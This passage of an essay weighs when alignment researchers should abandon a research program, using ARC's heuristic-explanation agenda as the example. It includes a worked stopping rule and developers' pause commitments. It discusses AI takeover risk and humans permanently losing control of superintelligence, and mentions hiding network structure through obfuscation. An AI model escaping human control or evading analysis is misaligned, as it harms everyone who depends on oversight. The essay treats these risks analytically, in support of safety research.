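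Winer also gave ARC's reason for watching training. Somebody could in principle apply indistinguishability obfuscation to a network's weights, which would make the finished network hopeless to analyze in the worst case. An explainer that follows training from the start can record each piece of structure before anything hides it.

This restatement allows more information in order to escape a counterexample, so it also needs testing. It leads ARC to conjecture that for any training procedure there is an explaining procedure that has access to the same random choices, takes a similar amount of time, and produces a good enough explanation. One training procedure with no such explaining procedure would refute the conjecture. Matolcsi pointed out a practical drawback of the restatement. If a company has stopped training models from scratch and only adjusts an old one, ARC has missed the beginning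 of training, and the company might have to start again.

ARC has since answered Matolcsi's main objection with a stronger claim. In 2025 it expected to treat some facts about pure computation as brute facts, such as how much a queen is worth to a chess program. Its 2026 position is that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that brute facts enter only with data from the outside world. If ARC now fails to explain a chess program, it can't attribute the failure to a brute fact. Lakatos would call this change progressive in theory, though nobody has yet confirmed the new claim on a trained network of any size. The part of the plan that Matolcsi called fuzzy has not advanced in the same way. Winer wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold.

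Christiano returned as ARC's director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 10% chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals, based on his confidence in two claims. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the plan is now specific enough to be shown wrong.

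The post was published by early August, so that period runs from about February to August 2027 and has not begun. Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September and was still running ARC in November. Winer's June post was still the newest on ARC's blog in mid-November, so ARC has reported neither the success nor the failure that would settle the matter.

### Writing a stopping rule in advance

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research program. He thought such a program could recover and that people could reasonably stay with it if they admitted the risk. Researchers who want a stopping point have to set their own, and they should set it before the results arrive, because afterwards almost any failure can look like a near miss.

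A stopping rule needs a named subproblem, a date, a result that would count as failure, and someone to judge it. ARC has published parts of such a rule. Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models, tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, would be a huge milestone. He gives a period of 6 to 12 months and says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training does, but his post does not name a judge.

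Here is what a complete rule could look like for this case. The details are invented, and ARC has not adopted them:

- Subproblem: use one method to estimate the accuracy of small networks trained on several different tasks, without sampling their outputs.
- Date: August 1, 2027.
- Failure: on more than half of a set of networks that ARC has not seen before, the method needs more computing than sampling does for the same accuracy.
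- Judges: two people outside ARC, at least one of whom expects it to fail.

A reply to Christiano's post shows why it matters who judges a proposed solution. A commenter wrote that their tool already computed the accuracy of several AlgZoo models exactly from the weights, including one with 432 parameters. The code was private, though the commenter offered to show it to ARC. Somebody has to decide whether this is an explanation in ARC's sense or a trick that works only for small models, and people with a stake in the answer shouldn't decide it alone. Matolcsi has said that a single method that explained several networks doing different tasks would impress and surprise him, but that he would need to see the details if the networks all did the same task.

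The subproblem also has to be one that the team would probably fail to solve if the plan can't work. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of working. The team has an 80% chance of solving the subproblem by the date if the plan can work, and a 20% chance if it can't. Failure then lowers the 10% to about 3%, and success raises it to 31%. If the two chances were 50% and 40% instead, failure would lower it only to 8% and success would raise it only to 12%, so after a year the team would have learned almost nothing about whether the plan can work.

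The first of these subproblems also saves work. Without a rule, a five-year plan takes five years and succeeds 10% of the time. With a review after one year, the team continues only 26% of the time, so the plan takes about two years on average. It now succeeds 8% of the time, because the team wrongly ends a fifth of the plans that would have worked. Each success therefore takes about 25 years of work instead of 50.

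A stopping rule should also specify exactly what to abandon. If ARC failed the review above, that would be a reason to drop its method for explaining networks. The method would count as one more failed approach to ELK, but ELK could still have a solution.

### The costs of the two mistakes

A researcher can mistakenly give up on a solvable problem or keep working on an unsolvable one. The expected loss from the first mistake is the value of the solution multiplied by the chance that the researcher would have found it. In the logarithmic case, that chance is about 5% over the next 100 attempts, even if a solution exists. A researcher who makes the second mistake loses the time and whatever else they would have done with it.

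The stakes in alignment make the first mistake look far worse. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. But the same stakes apply to every other project that might prevent this. A researcher who spends three years on an unsolvable formulation takes those years away from monitoring, security or another approach to alignment. High stakes are a reason for somebody to work on alignment, but they give little reason to prefer one approach over another.

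Christiano thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of success yields a gain of only 0.4 percentage points because there would probably be no takeover anyway, and because success would lower the risk without removing it. The gain is still large for such a small group. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, put the number of people working full-time on this approach at between 1 and 10. If a few hundred people were already doing the same work, one more would add much less, and the case for stopping would be stronger.

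The two mistakes also differ in whether people can undo them. Researchers can usually return to an abandoned problem, especially if those who left wrote down why, but they can't recover years wasted on an unsolvable one. This favors stopping early when there is plenty of time, but not when there is a deadline. In Patel's interview, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. In that case, researchers might never be able to return to a problem they abandoned in December 2026, and even a review in August 2027 might come too late to redirect anybody.

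Persisting can also do harm if other people are relying on the result, because developers may act as if a solution is coming as long as a respected group is working on one. A 37% probability that a solution exists can be high enough to justify a researcher looking for it, but it is far too low to justify a company building a system that is safe only if somebody finds it. After the same run of failures, researchers can therefore reasonably carry on while developers plan for having no solution.

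### What developers say they would do

Anthropic published an outline of such a plan in March 2023. Its "Core Views on AI Safety" described three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, hard but possible, or essentially impossible. In the third, Anthropic said, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. It saw its own role as gathering evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and raising the alarm so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous systems. If making AI safe proved nearly impossible, it suggested, people might halt AI progress while they worked on safety.

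The document also warned that the worst scenario could look like the best one until very powerful systems arrived, and said that Anthropic should act as though it might be in the worst one until it had enough evidence otherwise. This is the right default for a developer, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. Reassuring results from current models can't show which scenario is real. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

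On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different kind of commitment for OpenAI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, and that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow.

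If alignment turned out to be unsolvable beyond some level of capability, this scheme would in principle stop development at that level without first requiring a proof. That is an advantage over Anthropic's scenarios, because a developer is much more likely to see a long run of failures than a proof of impossibility. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on "confidence", which can rise because safeguards have improved or because competitors are catching up and a company wants to move on. Like any stopping rule, the limits would need a stated result and a judge who gains nothing from a favorable verdict.

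On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These are real delays, unlike a promise about a hypothetical future, but they are short compared with the 6 to 12 months in which Christiano hopes to learn whether ARC's approach can fail.
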